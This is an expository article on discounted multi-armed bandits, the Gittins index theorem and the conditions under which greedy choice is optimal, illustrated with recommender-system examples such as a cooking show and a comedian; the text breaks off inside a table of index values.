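# When greedy choice is optimal in discounted bandits, and when it is safe in recommender systems

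## Discounted bandits, greedy choice and the Gittins index

In a bandit problem, a chooser repeatedly picks one of several options whose payoffs are only partly known. Each choice yields a payoff, which also gives information about what that option may yield later. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler in front of a row of machines has to decide which arm to pull next, and statisticians call any option in such a problem an *arm*. Clinical trials were an early application, with drugs as the arms. *Multi-Armed Bandits and the Gittins Index* (Kleinberg, 2017) lists later applications on the web, including ad placement, price experiments and search.

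Recommender systems, the programs that choose which video, song or article a person sees next, face the same kind of choice. The simplest rule, called *greedy* or myopic, is to show whatever has the highest expected response right now. Under certain assumptions, probability theory gives an exact answer to whether this rule collects as much reward as possible over time. That answer doesn't settle whether the rule leaves the user better or worse off, since the reward is only whatever the system's designers decided to count. The exact answer comes first because it shows what the greedy rule leaves out.

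### Arms, rewards and beliefs

Suppose a video service has a single user, who visits once a day and sees one item. The items are the arms, and the reward is 1 if the user watches to the end and 0 otherwise. One item is a cooking show that the service has shown this user many times, and the user finishes it 60% of the time. Another is a comedian the user has never seen.

The service cares about later days, but less than about today. It multiplies a reward t days away by β^t, where β, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1, and it tries to maximise the expected value of

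r_0 + β r_1 + β² r_2 + β³ r_3 + …

With β = 0.9, a finished video tomorrow counts for 0.9 of one today, a finished video in a week for about 0.48, and one finished video every day for ever for 1/(1 − β) = 10. β can represent impatience or the chance that the user comes back. If the user leaves for good with probability 0.1 after each visit, regardless of what the service showed, the expected undiscounted total equals the expected discounted total for a user who always returns. This discounting is *geometric*, meaning that each further day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. The problem therefore looks the same tomorrow as it does today, apart from any changes in the arms.

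The *state* of an arm is all the information relevant to predicting its rewards. For a drama serial, the state might be the number of the next episode, while for an item of uncertain appeal it is a belief about that appeal. Suppose the service starts by treating every rate between 0 and 1 at which the user might finish a talk show as equally likely. After s finished viewings and f abandoned ones, Bayes' rule gives an expected rate of (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). This is one half at the start, two thirds after one finished viewing, and one half again after one finished and one abandoned viewing.

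Goldberg (2017), in *Multi-arm bandits*, explains why those two counts are enough. The order of the outcomes does not affect the belief. Each new viewing moves the counts by one step, with probabilities that depend only on the current counts. Replacing the random reward of each play with its expected value given the counts does not change the best policy. The learning problem therefore becomes a choice of which of several Markov chains (random processes whose next step depends only on their present state) to advance next.

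In the classical version, arms are *rested*, meaning that an arm changes state only when someone plays it. A *restless* arm can also change when no one plays it, as when a news item goes stale or a user's appetite for cooking shows returns after a week without one. Beliefs are a natural example of rested states. Russo (2023) notes in *Bandit processes and the Gittins Index Theorem* that if the service starts with independent beliefs about its items, its belief about an item it does not show does not change, because it gets no data on that item.

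Write x_i for the state of arm i and r_i(x_i) for its expected immediate reward in that state. The *greedy policy* always plays the arm with the largest r_i(x_i). The best achievable total F, on the other hand, satisfies

F(x_1, …, x_n) = max over i of { r_i(x_i) + β E[ F(x_1, …, x_i′, …, x_n) ] }

where x_i′ is the random state to which arm i moves when played. The expectation on the right is the *continuation value*, the expected discounted reward from the next step onwards. Greedy choice compares the r_i terms and ignores the rest.

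A computer could in principle solve this equation, but the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of items. Ten items with twenty possible states each give about ten trillion combinations. For decades the problem had a reputation for being hopeless. The statistician Peter Whittle told of a well-known researcher who was asked, after John Gittins had already solved it, what he would say to news of a solution. He replied that the problem was "not of such a nature that it can be solved".

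### The index

Gittins's solution gives each arm a score that depends on that arm alone. For an arm in state x, the *Gittins index* is

G(x) = sup over τ ≥ 1 of E[ r(x_0) + β r(x_1) + … + β^(τ−1) r(x_(τ−1)) ] / E[ 1 + β + … + β^(τ−1) ],  with x_0 = x.

The numerator is the expected discounted reward from playing only this arm up to time τ, and the denominator is the expected discounted time spent playing it. The index is therefore the highest rate of reward the player can get from the arm by choosing the best time to quit. The time τ must be a *stopping time*, which means that the player decides when to quit using only what they have seen so far. In *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, Weber illustrates this with David Kendall's advice to stop toasting bread seven seconds before it starts to smoke, which is not a stopping time because it requires knowing in advance when the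 smoke will start.

*Gittins Index Theorem* (Kesselheim, 2020) illustrates the formula with a deterministic arm that pays 1, 10, 1 and 1, then nothing (rewards here can exceed 1). The arm can be pictured as a serial with a dull first episode and an excellent second one. Let β = 1/2. Stopping after one episode gives a rate of 1/1 = 1, stopping after two gives (1 + 5)/(1 + 1/2) = 4, and stopping after three gives 6.25/1.75, about 3.6. Longer runs give even lower rates. The index at the start is therefore 4, although the immediate reward is only 1. If a greedy service also had an item that always pays 2, it would never show the serial's first episode and so would never reach the second.

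The index can also be defined by comparing the arm with a single alternative that gives a known reward λ every round. The player should take the alternative at once if λ is very high and start with the arm if λ is very low. The index is the value of λ at which the two choices are equally good. The player learns nothing from the alternative, and playing it doesn't change the arm, so if switching to it is right in one round, staying with it is right in the next. The player therefore only has to decide when to switch.

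One possible stopping rule is to play once and quit. It yields a rate of r(x)/1, and since the index is the best rate over all stopping rules, it follows that

G(x) ≥ r(x).

An arm's index is at least its immediate reward. Any excess comes from future plays of the same arm and the player's freedom to stop playing it.

That excess can come from a change in the arm itself or from what the service learns about it. In the serial, it arises because the second episode is better than the first. The talk show doesn't change, and the excess is the value of being able to find out that the show is good and then continue with it. *The Learning Component of Dynamic Allocation Indices* (Gittins and Wang, 1992) defines the *learning component* of an index as the index minus the expected immediate reward. It proves for several standard cases that when two arms have equal expected reward, the more uncertain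 one has the larger learning component. In Weber's table of indices for β = 0.9, an arm whose success rate is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1 has an index of 0.703 and an expected immediate reward of 0.5, so its learning component is 0.203. The excess is zero for an arm that can only get worse with play.

### The index theorem

By the *Gittins index theorem*, a policy maximises expected discounted reward if and only if it always plays an arm whose index is currently the highest. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, remark that the optimal policy is therefore greedy, but with respect to a subtler quantity than the immediate reward. Using indices also greatly reduces the computation. With ten arms of twenty states each, one computes 200 indices instead of solving for about ten trillion joint states.

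By the theorem, the greedy rule in the ordinary sense is optimal if and only if, in every situation it reaches, the arm with the highest immediate reward also has the highest index. The immediate rewards don't have to equal the indices or rank the other arms in the same order.

The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The arms are independent. What the user does with the comedian carries no information about the cooking show, and showing one does not alter the other.
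- The arms are rested.
- The player plays exactly one arm per round, and the reward depends only on the state of that arm.
- Discounting is geometric and the horizon is infinite.
- The player wants the largest expected sum of discounted rewards, and the rewards are bounded.

The Markov property makes the theorem easier to state but is not necessary. El Karoui and Karatzas (1993) prove optimality without it in *General Gittins index processes in discrete time*. The theorem depends much more on its other assumptions. Kleinberg calls it "beautiful but non-robust" and lists changes that break it, including correlated beliefs about the arms, delayed feedback, risk aversion and switching costs. Several of these are common in recommender systems. For example, beliefs about cooking shows are correlated, because a user who finishes one gives the service information about how they might respond to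 the others.

A case with only two rounds and no discounting shows why the horizon matters so much. The user will finish item A either always or never, with probability 1/2 each. The user will finish item B either half the time (probability 5/7) or every time (probability 2/7). If the service chooses as well as it can in the second round, opening with A gives 1.321 expected finishes and opening with B gives 1.286, so A should go first. Now suppose there is a third item that the user finishes at a known rate of 0.65. Opening with A now gives 1.325, opening with B gives 1.339, and opening with the new item gives 1.30, so B should go first. The order of A and B reverses because the new item improves the service's best option after a failure with B from a 0.5 chance of a finish to 0.65. Scores computed for each item separately would rank A and B the same way with or without the third item, so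 they cannot identify the best opening item in both cases.

Under the theorem's assumptions, such reversals cannot happen. If an arm is the right choice from a large set, it is also the right choice from any smaller set that contains it. Kleinberg shows that this property, the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, is equivalent to the index theorem. According to Kleinberg, nobody has found a short direct proof of the property, although it sounds natural enough to have one.

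### Weber's proof

Weber lists about twenty papers that prove the theorem. Most lecturers now use the proof in *On the Gittins Index for Multiarmed Bandits* (Weber, 1992). In that proof, a gambler pays a charge for each play, and Weber tracks the charges instead of the rewards.

*The fair charge.* Begin with one arm and a gambler who must pay λ each time he plays it. He can quit whenever he likes. He will agree to play at least once if some stopping time τ gives him

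E[ (r(x_0) − λ) + β (r(x_1) − λ) + … + β^(τ−1) (r(x_(τ−1)) − λ) ] ≥ 0.

Moving the λ terms to the other side and dividing by the expected discounted time turns this into the condition that λ is at most the ratio in the definition of the index. The highest charge he will accept is therefore G(x). At that charge, he plays until the index drops below the charge, and on average he breaks even.

*The prevailing charge.* Now suppose that whenever the index falls below the charge, the casino lowers the charge to the new index. Continuing is then always just worthwhile, so he never has a reason to leave. The prevailing charge is the lowest index the arm has had so far, so it never rises. For Kesselheim's serial with β = 1/2, the figures are as follows.

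| Episode | Reward | Index | Prevailing charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| later | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first episode the gambler pays 4 and receives 1, a loss of 3. In the second he pays 4 and receives 10, a gain of 6, which is worth 3 when discounted to the start, so he breaks even. From then on each reward equals its charge.

*No policy makes a profit.* If he quits between the first episode and the second, he is down 3. If he plays another arm for a round and then returns, the gain of 6 arrives a round later and is worth only 1.5, which leaves him 1.5 short. More generally, interrupting a stretch of constant charge never helps him. Partway through the stretch, the index is at or above the charge, so the rest of the stretch is worth at least zero to him, and delaying it cannot increase that value. With several arms, each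 with its own prevailing charge, his total profit is the sum of his profits on the separate arms, and none of these is positive in expectation. So for every policy, expected discounted reward is at most expected discounted charges.

*The index policy pays the most in charges.* Each arm has its own falling sequence of prevailing charges. A policy cannot change those sequences. All it can do is decide how to interleave them. In Weber's example one arm has charges 10, 10, 9, 5, 5, 3, … and another has 20, 15, 7, 4, 2, 2, …. A gambler who always plays the arm with the higher charge pays

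20, 15, 10, 10, 9, 7, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 2, …

which is simply both lists sorted from largest to smallest. Discounting gives earlier payments more weight, so no other order has a larger discounted sum: wherever a smaller charge stands immediately before a larger one, swapping them raises the total. When the arms evolve at random, one imagines fixing each arm's path in advance, so that two policies meet the same sequence of states on each arm and differ only in the order. The sorted order wins for every set of paths, and so it wins on average.

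*The index policy breaks even.* The index policy keeps playing an arm while the arm's index is above its prevailing charge, because every other arm has an index no higher than that charge. It leaves an arm only when the arm's index reaches a new low, where it equals the charge. The policy therefore never interrupts a stretch of play whose expected reward would have covered the charges, so its expected reward equals its expected charges.

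Put these together, writing π for the index policy and σ for any other:

reward(σ) ≤ charges(σ) ≤ charges(π) = reward(π).

Russo admires the argument but thinks only a sophisticated reader can be certain it is rigorous, and he teaches his students a different proof. Kesselheim's lecture notes fill in much of what the verbal version skips by dividing each arm's history into periods of constant charge and adding them up.

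The proof also shows why the assumptions matter. The sorting step requires every policy to face the same lists of charges. If an arm changed state while it waited, or if playing one arm altered another, different policies would produce different lists, and there would be no common lists to sort. The proof uses geometric discounting because a delay of k rounds then multiplies all of an arm's remaining rewards by β^k, which leaves its reward rate unchanged. With a fixed last day, the same delay would cut off some of those rewards.

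### A known item against an all-or-nothing one

Suppose again that the cooking show has a known rate of 0.6, and that this user will finish either all of the comedian's videos or none of them. The service estimates a 0.3 chance that the user will finish them all, and β = 0.9. Kleinberg calls an arm like the comedian *collapsing*, because a single play removes all uncertainty about it.

The best stopping rule is plain. Show the comedian once, quit if the user gives up on the video, and never quit otherwise. The expected discounted reward is 0.3 × 10 = 3. The expected discounted time is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7. The index is 3/3.7, or about 0.81. For general β, the same calculation gives

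G = 0.3 / (1 − 0.7β).

The comedian's rate rises from 0.3 to 0.81 entirely because we can stay after a success and leave after a failure. Always quitting after one showing gives a rate of 0.3, and so does never quitting (3/10).

The cooking show's index is just 0.6, since nothing about it will ever change. The index policy therefore shows the comedian first. The greedy policy compares 0.6 with 0.3 and picks the cooking show, and the next day it faces the same comparison and picks it again. It earns 0.6 × 10 = 6.0. The optimal policy earns 10 with probability 0.3. With probability 0.7 it earns nothing on the first day and then falls back on the cooking show, for 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. The average is

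0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 5.4 = 6.78.

Greedy choice thus gives up 0.78, or about 12% of what was available. The trial lowers the expected reward on the first day by 0.3 (from 0.6 to 0.3). It also has a 0.3 chance of adding 0.4 on every later day, and those days have a total discounted weight of 9, so the expected gain is 1.08. The trial is the right choice even though it fails seven times out of ten, leaving the service with 5.4 instead of 6.0. The greedy service can never discover its error, because it would have to show the comedian to get the evidence.

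The greedy choice is optimal when 0.3/(1 − 0.7β) is at most 0.6, that is, when β is at most 5/7, about 0.71. Below that level, later rewards are discounted too heavily to make up for a lower expected reward on the first day. Goldberg works through a similar case, in which a known arm always gives a reward of 3 and an unknown arm gives the same reward every time, equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4. The unknown arm has a lower expected reward, 2.5, and only one of its four possible rewards is better than 3. The greedy choice is the known arm, which is optimal when β is at most 2/3.

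Kleinberg shows that the index is always less than r(x)/(1 − β) for arms with non-negative rewards whose expected reward changes only because beliefs about it change, and that the index of a collapsing arm can take any value between r(x) and that limit. At β = 0.9 the limit is ten times the immediate reward. An arm's index comes near the limit only when success is very unlikely, and such an arm still has a low index if a success yields at most one finished video a day. If the alternative is a cooking show that the user finishes 60% of the time, showing the comedian once is worthwhile as long as the chance that the user likes him is above about 0.13. The greedy rule would not show him until that chance reached 0.6.

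## When the index and the immediate reward rank arms alike

Greedy choice was suboptimal in the example of the cooking show and the comedian because the cooking show had the higher immediate reward but the comedian had the higher index. By the index theorem, greedy choice is optimal if the same arm has both the highest immediate reward and the highest index in every reachable state.

The greedy policy can be optimal even if the index and the immediate reward rank the arms below the top one differently. Suppose one arm always pays 12, another always pays 4, and a third pays 1 the first time and 10 every time after that. For a patient player, the third arm is much better than the one that pays 4, but the immediate rewards rank it lower. This doesn't reduce the player's total reward, because the greedy and optimal policies both always play the arm that pays 12.

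Checking every reachable state is infeasible when there are many arms, so conditions on the arms themselves are useful. The index and the immediate reward are known to rank arms alike if either each arm's index equals its immediate reward, or the index is the same increasing function of the immediate reward for every arm.

### Arms that only get worse

An arm *deteriorates* if its expected reward never rises as someone plays it. A quiz show that loses some of its appeal with every episode would be an example. For such an arm, take any stopping time τ. Every reward before τ is at most the present one, so

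E[ r(x_0) + β r(x_1) + … + β^(τ−1) r(x_(τ−1)) ] ≤ r(x_0) · E[ 1 + β + … + β^(τ−1) ].

Dividing by the expectation on the right shows that no stopping rule earns a rate above r(x_0). Stopping after one play earns exactly that rate, so the index is r(x_0). The same argument applies in whatever state the arm reaches next. If all the arms deteriorate, the greedy policy is therefore the index policy for any β.

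Let one arm pay 10, 8, 5 and another 9, 7, 1, with nothing after that. The greedy policy alternates between them and collects

10, 9, 8, 7, 5, 1,

which is worth 33.55 at β = 0.9. Finishing the first arm before starting the second gives 10, 8, 5, 9, 7, 1, worth 32.99. The greedy list is just the six numbers sorted from largest to smallest. Nobody could do better with those numbers even if they were free to skip ahead within an arm.

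For deteriorating arms, this sorting argument needs weaker assumptions about discounting and the horizon than the index theorem does. It works for any discount weights that don't increase with delay. It also works with a finite horizon, because the first k greedy plays always collect the k largest rewards. If the arms decline at random, one can fix each arm's path in advance, as in Weber's proof, and the greedy policy produces the sorted list on every path without looking ahead. *The Gittins index is optimal for dynamic allocation with conditionally independent filtrations* (2023) also proves the converse for decreasing rewards, so the optimal strategies are exactly those that always choose the highest immediate reward.

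"Never rises" must hold for every outcome, not just on average. The talk show's expected finishing rate stays at 1/2 on average after one viewing, yet its index at β = 0.9 is 0.703, because the rate might rise to 2/3. More generally, if the next reward has a positive chance of exceeding the present one, playing a second time only when it does earns a rate above r(x_0). So the index equals the immediate reward in every state only if the arm deteriorates.

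That rules out most learning. Under Bayes' rule, the average of tomorrow's possible estimates equals today's estimate, so if the estimate can fall it can also rise, and an item with a fixed but unknown appeal does not deteriorate. An item can deteriorate while the system is still learning about it only if its appeal declines by enough to outweigh any favorable observation. For example, if each viewing of the talk show also halved the user's chance of finishing the next one, the estimate after a finished episode would be 1/3, below the initial 1/2.

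The condition suits material that people use up, such as a run of old episodes that declines in quality. It doesn't fit a taste that returns after a rest, because an arm that recovers while unused is restless.

### Arms that get better

Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 on the first play and 10 on every later play, while another always gives 4. At β = 0.9, the improving arm is worth 1 + 9 × 10 = 91 and the constant arm is worth 4 × 10 = 40. The greedy policy plays the constant arm because 4 is greater than 1. This leaves both arms' next rewards unchanged, so the policy makes the same choice every time and never gets the rewards of 10.

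The best stopping rule for the improving arm is never to stop. Its index is 91/10 = 9.1, or 1 + 9β for general β. The greedy choice of the constant arm is optimal only if 1 + 9β is at most 4, so β must be at most 1/3. If a reward tomorrow is worth more than a third of the same reward today, the player should choose the improving arm despite its low first reward.

The index and the immediate reward can still rank arms alike when the arms improve with use, though. Suppose several language courses each give a reward of 1 for the first lesson, 2 for the second and 3 for every lesson after that. At β = 0.9 the indices at those three stages are 2.71, 2.90 and 3. The index exceeds the immediate reward at the first two stages, but it rises with the immediate reward in the same way for every course. The greedy policy continues with whichever course is furthest along, which is optimal. If one course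 had a better third lesson than the others, its first lesson could have a higher index than the second lesson of another course, despite the lower immediate reward.

### Arms of the same two types

A similar relation between the index and the immediate reward can hold across all items when the service is learning. Suppose every item is either a hit, which this user finishes 80% of the time, or a dud, which the user finishes 20% of the time. The items differ only in the probability p that they are hits. Their types are independent, so the service learns nothing about the quiz shows from finding a hit among the comedians.

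Banks and Sundaram (1992), in *A Class of Bandit Problems Yielding Myopic Optimal Strategies*, studied the general version of this problem, with two or more independent arms, each producing rewards from one of the same two distributions. Discounting is geometric and the horizon is infinite, as the index theorem requires. They proved that an arm's index strictly increases with the probability that the arm is of the better type. Greedy strategies are therefore the only optimal ones, for every discount factor and every shape of the two distributions.

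The gambler from Weber's proof gives a short way to see why. Let μ_H and μ_L be the mean rewards of the better and the worse type, with μ_H > μ_L. The immediate reward is

p μ_H + (1 − p) μ_L,

which clearly increases with p. For the index, let the gambler pay the charge λ = G(p) for each play, at which his best stopping rule just breaks even. While he plays an arm of a given type, each play has the same expected profit, namely the mean of that type minus λ. If T_H and T_L are the expected discounted numbers of plays under his stopping rule for the two types, then

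p (μ_H − λ) T_H + (1 − p)(μ_L − λ) T_L = 0.

When p is strictly between 0 and 1, the charge λ lies strictly between the two means, so the first term is positive and the second is negative. If he plays an arm with a higher p and responds to rewards exactly as before, T_H and T_L stay the same, but the positive term gets more weight and the negative term gets less. He makes a profit, so he would accept a higher charge, which means the new arm has a higher index.

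Because all the arms share the same two types, the same function G(p) applies to each. The number p determines both an arm's expected immediate reward and how much the service has left to learn about it, so two arms with equal expected rewards are also equally uncertain. The service therefore never has a reason to prefer a less promising arm for the information it may bring.

The greedy service still learns a good deal. Suppose two items have probabilities 0.5 and 0.4 of being hits. The service shows the first, and if the user abandons it, the odds that it is a hit fall by a factor of four (0.2/0.8), so p drops to 0.2 and the service switches to the second item. In the cooking-show example, nothing could lower the estimate of 0.6, so the service never switched. In this case, evidence against a dud accumulates until another item looks better, unless all the others look just as bad.

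All-or-nothing arms, which succeed always or never, are easy to check. If the chance of success is p, the calculation in the previous section gives

G(p) = p / (1 − β(1 − p)),

which increases with p for every β. Take two such arms, one with p = 0.5 and the other with p = 0.3. At β = 0.9 their indices are 0.909 and 0.811, in the same order as their immediate rewards. Starting with the better prospect earns 6.35 in expectation, and starting with the other earns 6.15.

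Now let the second arm pay 1.5 instead of 1 when it succeeds. This could happen if the service counted minutes watched and the second comedian's videos ran half as long again. The figures become:

| Arm | Chance of success | Payoff | Immediate reward | Index at β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.909 |
| Second | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.45 | 1.216 |

The greedy policy still starts with the first arm when it should start with the second. If the first arm succeeds, the greedy policy also stays with it forever, although the second arm is worth trying because its index of 1.216 exceeds the first arm's certain reward of 1. The greedy policy earns 7.03 and the optimal policy earns 7.65, a loss of about 8%. For these two arms, the order of the indices reverses when β exceeds 0.4.

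Each arm still has only two types, and the arms are still independent, but they no longer share the same pair of types, because a success is now worth 1 on one arm and 1.5 on the other. Banks and Sundaram, in *Denumerable-Armed Bandits*, allow both the types and their number to vary between arms, and in that setting they characterise optimal strategies by the index itself. Sharing exactly two response distributions is a strong assumption for a recommender's catalogue, where a long film and a short clip differ in both the value and the likelihood of a good response.

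With more than two types, a weaker result holds. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) considers arms with a hidden state that the player observes only through noisy signals. It orders beliefs by the *monotone likelihood ratio*. One belief ranks above another if the ratio of its probabilities to the other's rises from worse states to better ones. For example, if a user's finishing rate for an item can be 0, 0.5 or 1, the belief (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) ranks above (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) because the ratios are 1/3, 3/4 and 2. Under conditions on the rewards, transitions and signals, the index rises with the belief in this order. So when all the arms' current beliefs are comparable, it is optimal to choose the arm with the highest belief.

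Two-type beliefs are always comparable, since one p is at least as large as the other, but three-type beliefs often are not. For example, the ratios of the entries in (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) to those in (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) are 3, 1/2 and 3, which neither rise nor fall throughout, so the monotonicity result does not rank this pair. Both beliefs have an expected finishing rate of 0.5, but the first leaves more to learn.

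### Two known distributions in an unknown order

Greedy choice is also optimal, for different reasons, in an older problem that closely resembles the one with hits and duds. There are two arms, X and Y. The player knows that one succeeds with probability a and the other with a lower probability b, but not which is which. Let ξ be the probability that X is the better arm. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) traces the name "two-armed bandit" to a 1956 paper by Bradt, Johnson and Karlin, which used it for this problem.

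The arms here are dependent. Let a = 0.8, b = 0.2 and ξ = 0.5. If the user finishes X, the probability that X is the better arm rises to 0.8, and the probability for Y falls to 0.2 even though the service has not shown Y. With independent hits and duds, the probability for Y would not have changed. The index theorem therefore does not cover this problem, and results for known distributions in an unknown order need their own proofs. Most work on the problem also uses a fixed number of trials without discounting. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) reports experiments in which the index policy still behaves almost exactly like the optimal one when there are two independent arms and a short horizon.

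Bradt, Johnson and Karlin proved that greedy choice is optimal when a + b = 1. In that case, a success on X and a failure on Y both have probability a if X is better, because 1 − b = a, and both have probability b if Y is better. The player therefore gets the same information from either arm, so the choice depends only on the immediate reward. They conjectured that greedy choice is also optimal for other values of a and b, and verified this for up to eight trials.

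The general case is harder because one arm can give more useful information than the other. Suppose a = 0.6, b = 0 and ξ = 0.6, so that the user never finishes one of the two items, and there are two days left. Showing X first gives an expected 0.36 finishes on the first day and 0.456 on the second. Showing Y first gives 0.24 and then 0.504, a better second day even though X is more likely to be the good item. The greedy choice is still right here, with a total of 0.816 against 0.744, but it isn't obvious that the gain from better information would always be too small to make up for the lower immediate reward over a longer run.

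Feldman (1962), in *Contributions to the "Two-Armed Bandit" Problem*, proved that the greedy choice is always optimal when the player knows the two reward distributions but not which arm has which. The result holds for any two distributions and any number of trials. He counted a loss of one unit for each trial of the wrong arm and showed that choosing the arm more likely to be correct minimises the expected loss. If the arms have success probabilities a and b, with a > b, each wrong choice lowers the expected reward by a − b, so the same rule also maximises the expected number of successes.

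Chen, Lin and Zhang (2024), in *A Confirmation of a Conjecture on Feldman's Two-Armed Bandit Problem*, give a proof for more general objectives that also shows how the original result works. Let Δ_n(ξ) be the gain, with n trials left, from playing X now instead of Y and choosing greedily afterwards. On the last trial,

Δ_1(ξ) = (2ξ − 1)(a − b),

which is positive when ξ is above 1/2 and negative when it is below.

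For a longer run, consider the plan of playing X, then Y, and then continuing greedily. Its expected total equals that of playing Y, then X, and then continuing greedily, because the player has seen both arms once in either case and the order carries no information. One can therefore compare "X now" with "X, then Y", and "Y now" with "Y, then X", and combine the differences. If a play of X leaves Y looking better, the greedy continuation plays Y anyway, so "X now" and "X, then Y" coincide. If X still looks better, the difference is Δ_(n−1) at the updated probability. The same reasoning applies after a play of Y. With ξ_X and ξ_Y for the updated probability that X is the better arm after a play of X or of Y, this gives

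Δ_n(ξ) = E[ max(Δ_(n−1)(ξ_X), 0) ] + E[ min(Δ_(n−1)(ξ_Y), 0) ].

In the two-day example, the right-hand side is 0.216 − 0.144 = 0.072, which is the difference between 0.816 and 0.744.

By symmetry, Δ_n is zero at ξ = 1/2. If it also increases with ξ, then X is the right choice above 1/2 and Y below it, for every number of remaining trials. Proving that it increases takes some care because ξ affects both the updated probabilities and how likely each outcome is. Chen and colleagues use a method similar to one in Rodman's *On the Many-armed Bandit Problem* (1978). They replace ξ and 1 − ξ with two weights that need not add up to 1, and prove by induction that raising the weight on X while holding the other fixed raises the suitably scaled advantage of X. Rodman's paper extends Feldman's result to two models with many arms and two distributions.

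*A PDE-Based Analysis of the Symmetric Two-Armed Bernoulli Bandit* (2022) measures a strategy by its *regret*, which is how much less it earns than a player who knew the better arm. Greedy choice is also optimal by this measure in the symmetric problem, and its regret is the same whichever arm is better.

### When the two cases are not mirror images

Feldman's problem has only two possible cases. Either the success probabilities of X and Y are (a, b), or they are (b, a). Kelley (1974), in *A Note on the Bernoulli Two-Armed Bandit Problem*, let the second case be any other pair (c, d), and found exactly when greedy choice remains optimal. Kim, Cha and Lee (2002), in *A Note on the Two Dependent Bernoulli Arms*, restate the answer. With three or more trials, at least one of these conditions must hold:

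- X is at least as good as Y in both cases (a ≥ b and c ≥ d).
- Y is at least as good as X in both cases.
- The two probabilities add up to 1 in both cases (a + b = c + d = 1).
- The cases are mirror images, so that (c, d) = (b, a).

If one arm is at least as good in both cases, the player has nothing useful to learn. If the probabilities add up to 1, the player learns the same from either arm, as explained above. Only the mirror-image condition lets greedy choice succeed when the arms offer different and useful information, and it requires an exact match between the cases.

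Outside these conditions, the optimal policy still has a simple form when neither arm is at least as good as the other in both cases. For each number of remaining trials there is a threshold probability at which the player should switch arms. Greedy choice is optimal only if the threshold is the same throughout. The cooking show and the comedian fit Kelley's set-up, with the pairs (0.6, 1) and (0.6, 0). If n undiscounted days remain, showing the comedian is worthwhile when the probability that the user will finish all his videos is at least

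0.6 / (0.4n + 0.6).

With one day left, the threshold is 0.6, the same as the greedy rule's. It drops to 0.43 with two days left, 0.33 with three and 0.13 with ten.

Keener (1985) proved in *Further Contributions to the "Two-Armed Bandit" Problem* that with two possible cases and an infinite horizon, the optimal policy uses a single constant threshold, with or without discounting. That threshold need not be the greedy one. For the comedian at β = 0.9, it is again 0.13.

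The third of Kelley's conditions can also cover a continuous range of possibilities. Kim and colleagues consider any prior under which the two success probabilities always add up to 1, and check that greedy choice is optimal with two trials. The equal-information argument extends this to any number of trials, since it doesn't depend on there being only two cases. For priors without such a structure, *Some Remarks on the Two-Armed Bandit* (Fabius and Van Zwet, 1970) characterises the optimal strategies by a recurrence. Fabius and Van Zwet caution that even properties that seem obvious need proof, since intuition about this problem has been wrong before.

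### When the total is worth more or less than its parts

A player might not want to maximise the expected total, as assumed so far, but instead want the best chance of reaching a target, or value each further success less than the one before. Nouiehed and Ross conjectured in 2018 that greedy choice maximises the probability of at least k wins in n trials, for every k and n, when each trial is a win or a loss and the player knows the winning probabilities but not which arm has which. They proved some cases, including k = 1 and k = n.

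Chen and colleagues settled the conjecture for two arms by asking a broader question. Let φ(x) be the value the player attaches to a total of x, and return to Feldman's two arms with known distributions in an unknown order. Let R_1 be a reward from the distribution that the player treats as better and R_2 a reward from the other. Playing the arm more likely to have the better distribution is optimal for every number of trials, every starting total and every ξ if and only if

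E[φ(u + R_1)] ≥ E[φ(u + R_2)] for every u.

The condition means that, with one trial left, a player who knew which arm was which would prefer the better distribution no matter how much they had already collected. Although the condition concerns only one trial, it guarantees that greedy choice is optimal over any number of trials. If φ(x) = x, the condition reduces to a comparison of means, and the theorem becomes Feldman's.

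When every reward is 0 or 1, the condition holds for any φ that never decreases, because the better distribution has a higher chance of adding 1. Taking φ to be 1 for totals of at least k and 0 below that proves the two-armed conjecture. Because the condition holds for any such φ, a player who dislikes risk can also follow the same greedy rule in this problem, even though risk aversion breaks the index theorem.

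Rewards with more possible values can fail the test. Suppose one show gives ten minutes of viewing or none, with equal chances, and another always gives four minutes. The uncertain show has the higher mean, 5 against 4. If the value of a total is its square root, a player starting from zero has an expected value of 1.58 from the uncertain show and 2 from the certain one. Starting from 100 minutes, the uncertain show is better, with an expected value of 10.24 against 10.20. The preferred distribution therefore depends on the amount already collected, which a rule based only on ξ does not use. Greedy choice may still be optimal for a particular combination of ξ, number of trials and starting total, but this is not guaranteed in general.

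For independent arms, Chen and colleagues leave open whether an index still exists when the player's utility is not linear, and whether greedy choice can still be optimal under some conditions.

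## What greedy choice loses when there is more to learn

When every item is either a hit or a dud, items with the same expected finishing rate are also equally uncertain. When the finishing rate can take many values, two items with the same expected rate can differ greatly in how much there is left to learn about them. Ranking items by immediate reward then no longer gives the same order as ranking them by the index.

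### Same estimate, different index

The talk show's finishing rate is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the user finishes the cooking show 60% of the time. At β = 0.9, the talk show has an expected reward of 0.5 and an index of 0.703. The optimal policy therefore shows it first, while the greedy policy always shows the cooking show.

Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, explains how to compute such an index by comparing the uncertain arm with a known reward λ. Let V(s, f) be the most the player can gain, compared with taking λ forever, after s finished and f abandoned viewings. With m = (s + 1)/(s + f + 2) for the expected rate,

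V(s, f) = max{ m − λ + β [ m V(s + 1, f) + (1 − m) V(s, f + 1) ], 0 }.

We can assume that learning stops after some large number of viewings and work backwards from there. λ is below the index if V is positive in the current state, and at or above it if V is zero, so bisection on λ quickly gives the index to any accuracy. The table shows the results for four records with the same expected rate.

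| Finished | Abandoned | Expected rate | Index at β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.703 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.635 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.601 |
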